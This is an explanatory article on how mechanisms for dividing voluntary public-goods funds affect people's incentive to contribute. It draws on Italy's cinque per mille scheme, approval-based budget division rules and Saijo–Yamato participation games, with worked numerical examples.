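# Participation incentives in voluntary public-goods funding: why efficient mechanisms can discourage contributions

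## What would make people willing to pay into a shared fund?

A public project, such as a park, a cancer laboratory or a street lamp, benefits everyone who values it, whether or not they paid for it. Governments fund most of these projects through taxes. Others depend on voluntary contributions, and someone has to decide how to divide the money among them. Economists and social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, have found that a procedure can divide such a fund very well and still give people little reason to pay into it.

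Italy runs a very large scheme of this kind. Under the *cinque per mille* ("five per thousand"), which dates from the budget law for 2006, a taxpayer can direct 0.5% of her income tax to a charity, a research institute, a sports club or some other eligible body. She writes the body's tax code on her return and signs. If she doesn't sign, the treasury keeps the money, so her tax bill is the same either way.

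*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 10 million taxpayers took part in 2017, for a payout of more than €300 million. These figures are correct as minimums but low. *Il 5 per mille per lo sviluppo del non profit* (2019), a study by the Italian ethical bank Banca Etica using revenue-agency data, puts the 2017 total at €495.8 million and the number of signers at over 14 million out of 41.2 million taxpayers, or about €35 per signer. The total reached €520 million in 2020, according to the revenue agency (Agenzia delle Entrate) in *5 per mille 2020*, and fell to just over €510 million two years later, according to its *5 per mille 2022, online gli elenchi degli ammessi e degli esclusi* (2023). Il Post's *A chi sono andati i soldi del 5 per mille* (2026) gives the newest figures, which are also the highest so far, with 18,460,316 signatures on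 2025 tax returns and more than €602 million for just under 96,000 bodies.

The law caps the total payout, so a signature can move less than the full 0.5%. Ferraro (2026), in *A chi vanno i fondi del 5 per mille?*, calculates that signers designated €604 million in the round paid in 2025, when the cap was €525 million. The treasury kept the other €79 million, so on average about 87 cents of each designated euro was paid out. The government has since raised the cap to €610 million, just above the latest payout. People who sign for a field, such as health research, without naming a body (about 2.7 million signatures in the latest round) don't decide which body gets their money. It is divided according to the choices of everyone else who signed for that field. The cancer foundation AIRC, the largest recipient, attracted choices worth €50.3 million in the round Ferraro examined, and redistribution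 raised its entitlement to €71.8 million.

Poland has a similar tax scheme and has raised the share that taxpayers can direct from 1% to 1.5%. Amazon used the same idea in AmazonSmile, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and let customers pick one of over a million non-profits to receive 0.5% of the purchase price. Brandt gives the program's total donations as $400 million in the lecture slides *Coordinating Charitable Donations*.

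In all these schemes, each participant names one organisation. This makes the incentive to take part easy to see, since her money goes where she sends it, subject to any caps. It also loses information, because most people could presumably name several organisations they would be glad to support.

### Projects, pools and distributions

Suppose Anna and Bruno each have €100 to direct. Anna would be glad to fund the library or the park, and Bruno the park or the gym. If Anna chooses the library and Bruno the gym, each sees €100 go to something they consider worthwhile, but if both choose the park, each sees €200 do so without either giving more.

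In the literature's terms, Anna and Bruno are *contributors*, people who may pay into the shared fund. Contributor *i* pays in an amount Cᵢ, which cannot exceed her budget Bᵢ. The *pool* is the sum of all contributions, here €200. A *distribution* δ divides the whole pool among the projects, with δ(x) going to project x. A *mechanism*, or *rule*, is a procedure that turns contributions and stated preferences into a distribution. A crude example is "everyone names one project and the money goes there."

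*Utility* measures how good a distribution is for a person. Write uᵢ(x) for the value to person *i* of each euro that goes to project x. Her utility from the whole distribution is then

uᵢ(δ) = Σₓ uᵢ(x) · δ(x).

This formula makes the strong assumption that the thousandth euro for the park counts exactly as much as the first, so nobody in the model cares about balance between projects or worries that the park already has enough.

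A project is acceptable to a person if she gets positive utility from it. Brandl and colleagues scale utility so that a euro given to her least-preferred acceptable project is worth 1. Much of the theory uses simpler *approval preferences*, under which a euro is worth 1 if it goes to an acceptable project and 0 otherwise. A person's utility is then the amount of money that goes to projects she accepts. Anna's utility is 100 when she and Bruno fund the library and the gym, and 200 when they fund the park.

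A distribution is *Pareto efficient* if no other distribution of the same pool makes some contributor better off and none worse off. Here, the only efficient distribution gives everything to the park. Moving a euro from the library to the park leaves Anna as well off as before and makes Bruno a euro better off, and moving a euro from the gym to the park does the same with their roles reversed. Funding the library and the gym is therefore inefficient. It is also inefficient for Anna and Bruno to each split their money evenly between their two acceptable projects, which gives the park €100, the other two projects €50 each, and each contributor a utility of 150.

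In this setting, efficiency depends only on how contributors fare, so a change that helps all of them counts as an improvement even if it hurts someone who did not contribute.

### Too little money, or the wrong mix

Anna and Bruno's only problem was coordination. All €200 came in, but it went to the wrong places, which we can call misallocation. An older and larger literature, from Paul Samuelson's 1954 work on public goods to a 1986 paper by Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian, is about a different failure, underprovision, in which the money never comes in.

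Suppose Anna and Bruno share a courtyard garden. Each has €100, and every euro spent on the garden is worth 60 cents to each of them. If both contribute everything, the garden gets €200, which is worth €120 to each of them. If both keep their money, each has €100. But whatever Bruno does, Anna gets back only 60 cents for each euro she contributes. The same is true for Bruno, so neither contributes, even though both would be better off if they both did. There is only one project here, so a better way of dividing the fund between projects would not help.

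The two cases differ in the *outside option*, meaning what a person can do with her money if she does not contribute. In the courtyard she can spend it on herself, and she values that more than what her own euro does for the garden. An Italian taxpayer who declines to sign cannot keep her 0.5%. It goes to the treasury, so she has reason enough to sign if she thinks at least one eligible organisation would use the money better. AmazonSmile customers were in much the same position, since they could not take the half per cent as a discount. Brandl and colleagues add two cases in which underprovision is less of a problem. An employer's matching programme may be generous enough that giving is the best choice regardless of what others do, or donors may already have set aside part of their income for charity and only have to decide which charity gets it.

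These people differ in how many euros their least-preferred acceptable project would have to receive for them to give up one euro of their own. The number is low for the taxpayer, perhaps close to zero. It is about one for a donor with a fixed charity budget, because she can always send the euro to an acceptable charity herself. For Anna in the courtyard, it is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. When the number is one or less, a mechanism can keep contributors by ensuring that each euro they put in yields at least one euro for projects they accept. When it is higher, that guarantee isn't enough, and people who would benefit anyway may leave others to pay.

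Brandl and colleagues suggest that residents of an apartment complex might use their preferred mechanism to pay for gardening or cleaning, and that homeowners on a street might use it for snow removal. In these settings, people can keep their money and still enjoy the result, so the theory's assumption about the outside option fits them much less well than it fits tax designation and charity budgets.

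Many people don't take part even when staying out saves them no money. Signing the Italian form costs nothing, yet only 35% of taxpayers do it, by Ferraro's figures. Some of the rest may prefer to leave the money with the treasury. Others may not have a favourite organisation, or may not have noticed the box. The definitions that follow don't address inattention, because they cover only what a mechanism must offer someone who has thought about the choice.

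### What counts as a reason to pay

In the library and park example with approval preferences, Bruno accepts both projects and has paid in €100, of which the mechanism spends €40 on the library and €60 on the park. Anna accepts only the library and is considering whether to pay in €100 of her own. If she does, how much must the library receive for the mechanism to treat her properly?

*Weak participation* is the least demanding condition. It requires that joining never lower a person's utility from the distribution, not counting the cost of her contribution. The library had €40 before Anna joined, so it must have at least €40 after. A mechanism could spend all of Anna's €100 on the park and still satisfy this condition. It therefore gives people almost no reason to contribute, though it does ensure that joining won't make the distribution worse for them.

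Researchers who study budgets of a fixed size often use a stricter condition, called strict participation. It requires a newcomer's projects to gain a larger *share* of the budget, unless they already have all of it. The library's share was 40% before Anna joined, so it must now get more than €80 of the €200 pool. The mechanism could meet this condition by putting €41 of her €100 into the library and the remaining €59 into a park she has no use for. Even so, some well-known rules fail it. *Fair mixing* (2017) compared rules under approval preferences and found that all of them satisfy plain participation, under which the share must not fall. The utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of utilities, and the egalitarian rule, which gives priority to the worst-off, both fail the strict version.

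*Decomposability* requires that a distribution can be split into personal parts, δ = δ₁ + … + δₙ, so that each δᵢ adds up to exactly what person *i* paid and goes only to projects she accepts. Anna's €100 can go only to the library, so the library must receive at least €100. If it received only €90, some of her money would have to go to the park. The condition matters most when nobody collects the money. A coordination service for charity donors might only recommend where each member should send a cheque, and a member will probably ignore a recommendation to fund something she rejects.

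The most demanding of these conditions is *contribution incentive-compatibility*. Each extra unit that a person contributes must raise her utility from the distribution by at least one unit, counted in money to her least-preferred acceptable project. In symbols, write f(C) for the distribution that the mechanism selects when the contributions are C. The condition says that

uᵢ(f(C)) − Cᵢ

never falls as Cᵢ rises, with everyone else's contributions held fixed. For Anna this means that her €100 must add at least €100 to the €40 that was already there. The library needs €140.

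| Condition | Least the library must receive once Anna has paid €100 |
|---|---|
| Weak participation | €40 |
| Strict participation | more than €80 |
| Decomposability | €100 |
| Contribution incentive-compatibility | €140 |

The last figure matters most because it equals what Anna could achieve without the mechanism. If she had given her €100 directly to the library, it would have had her €100 and Bruno's €40. A mechanism that delivers less leaves her worse off than giving directly. The condition applies to every increment, so the incentive covers the last euro as well as the first. If a contributor's outside option is worth no more than one unit per euro, she can do no better than to pay in her whole budget, whatever the others do.

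Meeting one condition in the table does not, in general, guarantee meeting the ones above it. Suppose that once Anna joins, the mechanism puts her €100 into the library and moves all of Bruno's money into the park. This is decomposable, since each person's money is in a project that he or she accepts. But the library has only gone from €40 to €100, because Bruno's money has left it, so Anna has paid €100 for a gain of €60. A table in Brandt's *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences* lists a rule that is decomposable and efficient but fails even weak participation.

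A mechanism can also satisfy contribution incentive-compatibility without being decomposable. In the earlier example, Anna accepts the library and the park, and Bruno accepts the park and the gym. A mechanism could give a lone contributor's money to the library if it is Anna and to the gym if it is Bruno. When both pay €100, it could put €100 into the park and €100 into a statue that neither wants. Anna's utility is then 100, whereas it would have been 0 had she stayed out, so she gets the full value of her contribution. The same is true of Bruno. Contribution incentive-compatibility therefore holds, even though spending half the pool on the statue wastes the whole gain from cooperation. Brandl and colleagues also show by example that the two properties are independent. They suspect, but have not proved, that every efficient mechanism that satisfies contribution incentive-compatibility is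 also decomposable.

The definitions also apply when people like some acceptable projects more than others, as in this example from Brandl and colleagues, with names and euros added. Anna gets 1 unit of utility from each euro spent on the library and none from the park. Bruno gets 1 from each euro spent on the library and 3 from each euro spent on the park. Each pays in €100. A euro adds 3 to their total utility if spent on the park and 2 if spent on the library, so a mechanism that maximises the total puts all €200 into the park. This is Pareto efficient because any other division would lower Bruno's utility. Anna's utility is 0, but it would also have been 0 if she had stayed out and Bruno had funded the park alone, so weak participation holds only because she is equally well off either way. The other three conditions fail because the library's share of the pool is zero whether or not Anna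 joins, her €100 gains her nothing, and her contribution can't be attributed to a project she accepts.

The Nash product rule, which maximises the product of utilities weighted by contribution, would instead give €150 to the library and €50 to the park. Anna's utility is then 150. Bruno's is 150 + 3 × 50 = 300, against the 100 he would have had if Anna had funded the library without him. Both gain more than they put in. The distribution also decomposes, with Anna's €100 going to the library and Bruno's split evenly between the two projects. It is efficient too, so the demands do not conflict in this small case.

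Bruno might still regret paying into the fund. If he had given his €100 directly to the park while Anna funded the library, his utility would have been 400. Contribution incentive-compatibility does not rule this out, because it measures his alternatives by his *least*-preferred acceptable project. That standard is arguably too weak for a donor who can give directly to her favourite charity.

### Whose money it is

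Many cities now use participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of the municipal budget. This also means dividing a sum among projects according to people's preferences, but the sum belongs to the city. A resident who dislikes the result cannot withdraw her portion, and the budget is no smaller if she stays at home. She has no Cᵢ to raise or lower, so contribution incentive-compatibility does not apply. Dividing a fixed budget is mathematically the same problem as choosing a lottery over projects, with shares of money in place of probabilities. The older theory developed around that problem, which is why it is framed in terms of shares and gave the figure of €80 for the library. When people own what they put in, a contributor who leaves takes her money with her, so it is natural for her to ask for the €140.

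Ownership also changes how much weight each person should carry. Equal weight is the obvious starting point in a city vote, but in a voluntary pool it would drive away large contributors. Suppose Anna, who accepts only the library, pays in €10, and Bruno, who this time accepts only the park, pays in €190. A rule that weights them equally sends €100 to each project. The park gets €90 less than if Bruno had given to it directly, so next year he will bypass the pool. Brandl and colleagues therefore weight each person by contribution size, and they point out that the unweighted version of their rule fails both decomposability and contribution incentive-compatibility.

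The drawback is that larger contributors have more say. This is hard to object to when private donors pool their own gifts, because they would have had the same say without the pool. It is easier to object to in tax designation, where the signer directs money she could never have kept. The Italian scheme nonetheless treats the 0.5% as if it were hers, so the higher her income, the more her chosen organisation receives. Ferraro estimates that the 35% of taxpayers who sign account for 55% of income tax revenue. Someone who regards that money as the public's might reasonably prefer every signature to direct an equal amount. But that would reduce how much a high earner's signature sends to the causes she supports, which would weaken her incentive to sign.

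## Why do simple votes and utilitarian maximisation drive contributors away?

"One person, one vote" can mean that each person decides where her own money goes, as taxpayers do when they sign the Italian form, or that everyone has an equal vote on where all the money goes, as residents do in participatory budgeting. In a voluntary pool, the first system gives people a good reason to pay, but the money tends to be spent badly. The second gives them a good reason to pay as little as possible.

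### A vote over your own money

Brandt compares rules using an example in which five people each pay €1 into a pool that can fund four projects, a, b, c and d. The table shows which projects each person accepts and her utility from three ways of spending the €5. The notation 3a + 2b means that a receives €3 and b receives €2.

| Person | Accepts | 2a + b + c + d | 3a + 2b | 5a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
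| 1 | a, c | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | a, d | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | b, c | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | b, d | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | a | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | | 12 | 13 | 15 |

Suppose each person splits her euro equally between the projects she accepts. Person 5 puts her whole euro into a, the other four each put 50 cents into each of two projects, and the result is 2a + b + c + d. Each person's split stays the same when someone else joins or leaves, so every euro she contributes adds exactly one euro to the projects she accepts, which is the minimum that contribution incentive-compatibility requires.

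The result is still inefficient, because 3a + 2b would give person 5 another euro without making anyone else worse off. Persons 1 to 4 each accept exactly one of a and b, and exactly one of c and d, so each gets one euro's worth whether two euros are split equally between a and b or between c and d. Person 5 benefits only if the money goes to a and b. Any distribution that funds both c and d can therefore be improved by moving equal amounts from c and d to a and b.

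Asking each person to name a single recipient, as the Italian form does, can produce a worse result than 3a + 2b. If persons 1 and 3 name c, persons 2 and 4 name d, and person 5 names a, the result is a + 2c + 2d. Person 5 then gets €1 instead of €3, and the other four are no better off. Nothing in the system corrects this. Person 1 has no reason of her own to switch from c to a, because her euro is worth the same to her in either, and she cannot see from the form that switching could help someone else.

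### An equal vote over everyone's money

Now suppose the five can pay whatever they like and each controls a fifth of the total, which they again split equally between the projects they accept. If person 5 pays €2 instead of €1, the pool rises to €6 and everyone directs €1.20. Project a receives 40% of the pool regardless of who pays what, so its funding rises from €2 to €2.40, and person 5 has paid an extra euro to add 40 cents to it. An extra euro from person 3 or 4 would also add 40 cents to the projects they accept, and one from person 1 or 2 would add 60 cents.

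Person 5 does better by paying less. Cutting her payment from €1 to one cent reduces a's funding by about 40 cents but saves her 99, and she still directs a fifth of the pool. The rule therefore gives people a reason to join but not to pay more than a token amount. If all five do the same, they will have equal votes over five cents. She could also sign up her relatives at a cent each, and each of them would direct as much of the pool as someone who had paid €1,000.

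Weighting each person in proportion to her contribution removes this problem, but a rule that lets the majority decide where all the money goes can still drive contributors away.

### Giving everything to the most-approved project

The utilitarian rule, which maximises total utility, gives all €5 to a, because a has three approvals and the other projects have two each. Total utility is 15, against 13 for 3a + 2b. This is efficient, since taking any euro from a would leave person 5 worse off.

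Persons 3 and 4 get no utility from the distribution. If person 3 withholds her euro, a still has the most approvals and receives €4. Her utility from the distribution is still zero, but she now has a euro to keep or give to b. The same is true of person 4. The total of 15 therefore depends on both of them continuing to pay for a project that is of no use to them.

If both leave, the pool shrinks to 3a. They may then agree to fund b together, which produces 3a + 2b, but they have to arrange that without the pool, which is supposed to provide this coordination. If person 3 instead gives to c and person 4 to d, each sees only €1 go to something she accepts, rather than the €2 they could have given to b.

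The rule does reward some contributors. Without person 5, all four projects have two approvals, and if the mechanism splits the remaining €4 equally between them, a gets €1. When she joins, she breaks the tie and a gets €5, so her €1 contribution raises a's funding by €4. But this happens only when one more vote changes the winner, which is rare in a large pool. Brandl and colleagues imagine an Italian tax form that lets people list several organisations, with all the money going to the one with the most approvals. One more signature would hardly ever change the winner, and taxpayers who didn't think the winner worth funding would stop signing.

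Weighting people by what they pay turns the contest into something like an auction. In the five-person example, project a then has a weight of €3. If Person 3 paid €2, b and c would each have a weight of €3 too, and she could still get nothing if the mechanism broke ties in favour of a. If she paid €2.01, b and c would both overtake a, and the entire pool of €6.01 would go to projects she accepts. This gives people a reason to outbid the majority if they can afford to and to stay away if they can't. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which economists use to elicit honest valuations, doesn't help because it also implements the utilitarian choice.

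Researchers still study the utilitarian rule partly because, under approval preferences, nobody can gain by lying about what they approve of. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) counts it among the reasonable strategyproof rules, but notes that such rules severely violate either efficiency or fairness. The utilitarian rule violates fairness. In *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy* (2024), the economist Hervé Moulin calls its disregard for minorities a "fatal flaw".

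In a voluntary pool, this unfairness is closely connected to the missing incentive, because any rule that fails Moulin's minimal test of fairness also fails contribution incentive-compatibility. The fairness test, *individual fair share*, requires that each of *n* people see at least 1/*n* of the budget go to projects she accepts, which is €1 when everyone pays €1. Contribution incentive-compatibility guarantees at least this much, because her utility cannot be below zero before she pays and must rise by at least €1 when she does. The need to keep members of a minority paying therefore protects them, even if nobody values fairness for its own sake.

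An obvious fix is to require decomposability. Adding this requirement to the utilitarian rule gives the conditional utilitarian rule, which restores the incentive to contribute but is no longer efficient. Decomposability isn't enough, because the mechanism can still offset a newcomer's money by moving someone else's. In a conference presentation, Brandl and colleagues describe a man called Felix whose euro goes into the only project he accepts while another contributor's euro leaves it. The distribution is efficient with or without Felix, but he gains nothing from contributing his euro.

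### Putting the worst-off first

The utilitarian rule can leave some people with nothing. One possible remedy is the egalitarian rule, which raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. In the five-person example it chooses 2.5a + 2.5b, which gives everyone 2.5. No distribution can do better for the worst-off, because persons 1 and 4 have no acceptable project in common and must share €5 between them.

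Everyone now gets more than she paid, and persons 3 and 4 have no reason to withdraw, but person 1 does. Without her, the rule would divide the other four euros as 2a + 2b, which she values at 2. Joining raises that to 2.5, so she pays €1 to gain 50 cents. The same is true of person 2.

The problem is clearer when one side is much larger. Suppose nine people accept only a, one person accepts only b, and each contributes €1. The egalitarian rule gives each project €5, since any other split would leave someone with less than €5 for the project they accept. If another supporter of a joins and contributes €1, each project gets €5.50, so half of her euro goes to b. If there were ten projects, each with supporters who accept no other, only ten cents of her euro would go to a.

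The original nine do badly as a group. They paid €9 and a received €5, when they could have given it €9 themselves. The lone supporter of b paid €1, and b received €5. The outcome easily satisfies individual fair share for each person, so that condition isn't enough to keep groups contributing to the pool.

Contribution incentive-compatibility is a stronger requirement for groups with the same preferences. If the nine supporters of project a join one at a time, each arrival must raise the amount going to a by at least €1, so a must have at least €9 once all nine have paid. Brandl and colleagues conclude that, for any group whose members approve the same list of projects, the mechanism must spend at least the group's combined contribution on that list. The egalitarian rule fails because it does not take into account how many people want the same thing.

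*Fair mixing* shows that when a vote over a fixed budget uses the egalitarian rule, my vote changes nothing if somebody with exactly the same preferences is already voting, so I might as well stay at home. Moulin considers this the rule's fatal flaw. *Fair mixing* does acknowledge that treating people with the same preferences as one person can make sense in some settings, such as a club that must offer important training to all its members. That reasoning is harder to apply when each person has contributed their own money.

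Weighting by contribution doesn't fix the rule. A weighted version could equalise utility per euro paid, but when everyone pays €1, the pool still gives €5 to *a* and €5 to *b*. If the nine supporters of *a* gave their money to one person in the group, who then contributed all €9, the weighted version would give €9 to *a* and €1 to *b*. Supporters of *a* would therefore have good reason to form a smaller pool of their own before joining this one.

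### Letting people choose in turn

Another approach, *serial dictatorship*, lets people choose in order. The first person restricts the whole pool to projects she accepts. If the next person accepts any of the remaining projects, she narrows the choice to those. Otherwise, her preferences have no effect. This continues down the list.

If the five people choose in numerical order, person 1 limits the choice to a and c, and person 2 reduces it to a. Persons 3 and 4 don't accept a, so they have no say. Person 5 does accept it, and the result is 5a, the same as under the utilitarian rule. If persons 3 and 4 came first instead, the result would be 5b, and the other three would get nothing. Both outcomes are efficient, because everyone whose wishes counted already has the full €5, and helping the others would leave one of them worse off. In both cases, the people who get nothing would do better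 to keep their money. A person near the bottom of the list pays for other people's choices unless she happens to agree with them.

Averaging over all possible orders solves the incentive problem. The resulting rule is called *random priority*, although with a divisible pool nobody has to draw lots, and the mechanism can simply give each project its average. When someone joins, she can take any place in an existing order. If she takes the top place, all the money goes to projects she accepts. In any other place, her arrival never reduces the share going to those projects. Write s for that share before she joined and s′ for the share afterwards, with *n* people in the pool including her. Averaging over the *n* places gives

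*n* · s′ ≥ 1 + (*n* − 1) · s.

If everyone pays €1, the left side is her utility after joining and (*n* − 1) · s is her utility before, so her contribution raises her utility by at least €1.

Random priority is inefficient. Using the shares that *Fair mixing* calculates for an equivalent example, the five-person pool would divide into about €2.33 for a, €1 for b and 83 cents each for c and d. The money for c and d is wasted, as it was under equal splitting. Dividing it equally between a and b would raise person 5's utility from 2.33 to 3.17 without changing anyone else's. Random priority is also very hard to compute exactly. Twenty people can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, and the simulations in *Fair mixing* tried this rule with no more than ten people because it became so slow.

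### Why turning out to vote is different

In an older literature, maximising total welfare encourages people to take part. It starts from the *no-show paradox*, which Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described in 1983. Under some voting rules, a person can get a result she prefers by not voting. As Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2019) recount, Moulin showed in 1988 that the paradox affects every single-winner rule that always elects a candidate who beats each of the others head-to-head. Scoring rules, which award points for each place on a ballot and elect the candidate with the most points, avoid the paradox.

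Even rules designed for dividing money can leave people worse off for voting. The blockchain network Optimism has used votes to divide its own fund among projects that have already done useful work. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) finds this problem in some of the voting rules it examines, including one that funds a project only if enough people vote for it. Suppose a project is just short of that quorum, and a voter wants it to receive a tiny amount and nearly all the money to go elsewhere. Her honest vote would lift the project over the threshold and give it a large sum, so she would do better not to vote.

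In *Incentives for Participation and Abstention in Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer studied the question for rules that choose by lottery, which are in effect rules for dividing a fixed budget. They then proved in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) that every mechanism that maximises total welfare is immune to the paradox. Let p be the distribution that the mechanism chooses when a certain voter takes part and q the one it chooses when she doesn't. Because p maximises the total utility of the whole group, switching from q to p cannot lower that total. Because q maximises the total utility of everyone except her, the same switch cannot raise the others' total. Her own utility is the difference between the two totals, so it cannot fall. The argument also applies to a group of voters who decide together whether to turn out, with their combined utility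 in place of hers.

The paper also proves a partial converse for mechanisms that can produce any outcome, give the same result if every voter is duplicated, and ignore the addition of two voters with exactly opposite preferences. If voters can hold any preference and its opposite, the only such mechanisms under which a group never lowers its combined utility by turning out are those that maximise welfare. Someone who knew this literature would reasonably expect the utilitarian rule to attract contributors to a funding pool.

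However, the theorem assumes there are no payments, and its proof depends on that assumption. The proof compares p and q as two ways of dividing the same budget, and the mechanism could choose either one with or without the voter. But when a contributor stays out of a pool, her money stays out too, so there is less to divide.

The result still holds for *shares* of the pool when the utilitarian rule gives everyone an equal vote. If a share s of the money was already going to projects that a newcomer accepts, that share cannot fall when she joins. Let P be the pool before she joins and c her contribution. Her utility was s · P and is now at least s · (P + c), so she gains at least s · c. Contribution incentive-compatibility would require a gain of c. For person 3 in the example, s is zero, so the theorem does not guarantee her any gain from her euro. A voter can accept having no guaranteed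 gain because she has lost only the time it took to vote, but someone who has paid cannot.

Brandt's table of rules lists both the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule as satisfying weak participation but failing contribution incentive-compatibility. Even strict participation, which neither rule satisfies, would give contributors only a slightly stronger guarantee, since it requires only that a newcomer's projects gain a slightly larger share of the pool.

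These guarantees also help least with the people who most need persuading. Someone can be confident that nearly all her money will go to the projects she supports if they already get nearly all of the pool, but then other people are already funding what she wants. If those projects get nothing from the pool, she has no assurance about where her money will go.

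## Why do people stay out when they will benefit anyway?

Neither Anna nor Bruno would pay for their courtyard garden. By the early 1980s, economists had designed several mechanisms that produce exactly the right amount of a shared good like this. In designing them, economists assumed that everyone who benefits has joined. When joining is voluntary, many people do better by staying out.

### Ten households and one street

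Suppose ten households want lighting on their street. Each hour of light per night costs €100 a year, and they can buy any fraction of an hour. Any household would buy the first hour if nobody else did. After that, y hours are worth €100 × ln y more to each household than one hour, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each further hour therefore adds less value, so the second hour is worth €69 to each household and the tenth is worth €11.

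Samuelson's rule for the efficient amount is to keep buying light as long as extra light is worth more to all the households together than it costs. When the street has y hours of light, extra light is worth €100/y per hour to each household, or €1,000/y to all ten. That equals the price of €100 when y is 10, so the street should have ten hours.

If the households give what they like, each compares the price with its own benefit alone. Once the street has one hour of light, further light is worth less than €100 per hour to each household, so giving stops. It would stop at the same point even if a hundred households lived on the street. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analysed this kind of giving, in which each person takes the others' gifts as fixed.

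### Mechanisms that work once everyone has joined

In 1977, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published a mechanism whose *Nash equilibria* are Pareto efficient. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing only her own choice. But the mechanism could leave some participants worse off than if the good did not exist, as Saijo and Yamato (2001) describe in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*. Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker soon removed this flaw with mechanisms that lead to a *Lindahl equilibrium*.

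In a Lindahl equilibrium, each person has their own price per unit of the good. The prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at those prices everyone wants the same amount. In an ordinary market, everyone faces the same price and people buy different quantities. Each of the ten households on the street would face a price of €10 per hour of light. An extra hour is worth €100/y to a household, so each asks for ten hours and pays €100. A household that cared more about light than the rest would face a higher price, so that its demand still matched theirs.

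These prices are hard to find without knowing what people want. In Walker's mechanism, each household names a number, which may be negative, and the hours of light equal the sum of all ten numbers. Each household's price is €10 plus the difference between the numbers named by the next two households on a circular list. A household therefore can't affect its own price, but it can move the total to any level by changing its own number. If the households stop changing their numbers, each must be getting the amount it wants at the price it faces, so the result is a Lindahl equilibrium. The differences add up to zero across all ten households, so the payments exactly cover the cost.

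Each participant in a Lindahl equilibrium is at least as well off as she would be if she kept her money and there were no public good. Economists call this condition *individual rationality*. It does not guarantee that people will take part, because a household that stays out of a street-lighting scheme still gets whatever light the others buy.

### The decision to join

Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, study a *participation game* that they had introduced ten years earlier. In the first stage, everyone decides at the same time whether to join. In the second, those who joined learn who else did and then use the mechanism, which binds only them. People who stayed out pay nothing and have no say in how much of the good is provided, but they still benefit from it.

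If k households join, the mechanism chooses what is efficient for those k. Each faces a price of €100/k per hour, they all ask for k hours, and each pays €100. The k-th household to join therefore raises the light from k − 1 hours to k, which is worth this much to it:

€100 × ln(k / (k − 1))

| Households that join | Hours of light | Value of the last hour to the last household in | What it pays |
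|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | €69 | €100 |
| 3 | 3 | €41 | €100 |
| 5 | 5 | €22 | €100 |
| 10 | 10 | €11 | €100 |

The gain is below €100 for every k of 2 or more, so a household will leave if at least one other is staying in. The last household stays because it is willing to pay full price for the first hour. Exactly one household therefore joins, and the street gets one hour of light instead of ten, which is no more than a collection box would have funded.

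Each household would be €130 better off if all ten joined than if it got one hour of free light. But once the other nine have joined, the tenth saves €100 by staying out and loses light worth €11.

Every euro a household pays adds a euro's worth of light, so the mechanism satisfies contribution incentive-compatibility, but that isn't enough to persuade people to contribute when they could spend the money on themselves.

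Saijo and Yamato see the same problem in international treaties, which countries join by ratifying. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, but President Bush announced in March 2001 that it would not ratify. They also mention Japan's public broadcasting fee, which the law required every household to pay. Many didn't pay because the state rarely punished them.

### Who would stay in?

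The result doesn't depend on the street's ten households being identical. Suppose household *i* values extra light βᵢ times as much as in the example, and let B be the sum of the βs. In the Lindahl equilibrium, the street gets B hours and household *i* pays €100 × βᵢ. If it leaves, it loses light worth €100 × βᵢ × ln(B / (B − βᵢ)). It will stay only if the logarithm is at least 1, so βᵢ must be at least 63% of B.

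Two households can't both account for the 63% of the total that makes staying in worthwhile, so at least one always wants to leave, and often both do. In a two-person example from Saijo and Yamato, the β's are 2 and 3, and even the person with the larger β, 60% of the total, does better by staying out.

These households' willingness to pay doesn't depend on how rich they are. Saijo and Yamato also consider people who would spend a fixed share of their income on the good if they had to buy it alone. Two identical people of this kind will both join only if that share is at least half. The minimum share rises to about 80% for three people, about 97% for ten, and more than 99.8% for a hundred. This fits Mancur Olson's 1965 conjecture that larger groups are less likely to provide public goods.

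All of this assumes that someone who stays out expects everyone else to join. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in a later paper with the same title as their 2001 one, ask how pessimistic a person would have to be to join. In the street example, if a household expects five others to stay out, the remaining four will buy four hours. By staying out, it loses light worth €92 but saves €100, so it stays out. If it expects six others to stay out, it loses light worth €120, so it prefers full participation. In a group of a hundred, a person would have to expect at least 63 others to stay out before joining. Individual rationality amounts to assuming the worst case, in which nobody else joins.

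Giving up efficiency doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the street relies on voluntary giving, and each household gives €10 towards the single hour of light. If one household can commit beforehand to giving nothing, the other nine will make up the missing €10, since they still want the full hour. Saijo and Yamato show that people have a reason to opt out of voluntary giving in this way under a wide range of preferences.

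They also prove a result for any mechanism in which a newcomer's arrival never increases the total that the others pay. Each euro she pays then adds at most a euro's worth of the good, so she will stay out if the others are already funding enough that she values the next euro's worth at a euro or less. A mechanism can avoid this only if the others pay more because she has joined, as they do in some matching schemes.

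### Charging the people most likely to leave

In a participation game, people decide whether to join before they know the plan. Healy (2010) reverses the order in *Equilibrium participation in public goods allocations*. The mechanism announces how much of the good to produce and what each person should pay, and each person then decides whether to pay. If someone doesn't pay, the group produces whatever the remaining money will buy.

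Healy gives an example with two people, here called Anna and Bruno, who have €50 each. A unit of the good costs €10. Anna values y units at 21y − 2y² euros and Bruno at 77y − 9y², so the efficient amount is four units. The Lindahl prices are equal, so Anna and Bruno should each pay €20. If both pay, Anna ends up with the equivalent of €82. If she withholds her €20, Bruno's money still buys two units and she ends up with €84, so she doesn't pay.

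Now suppose the mechanism charges Anna €30 and Bruno €10. Anna gets €72 if she pays. If she doesn't, Bruno's €10 buys only one unit and she gets €69, so she pays. Bruno pays too, because that gives him €204 rather than €200. Raising Anna's charge makes her worse off but keeps her participating, because more of the good now depends on her payment.

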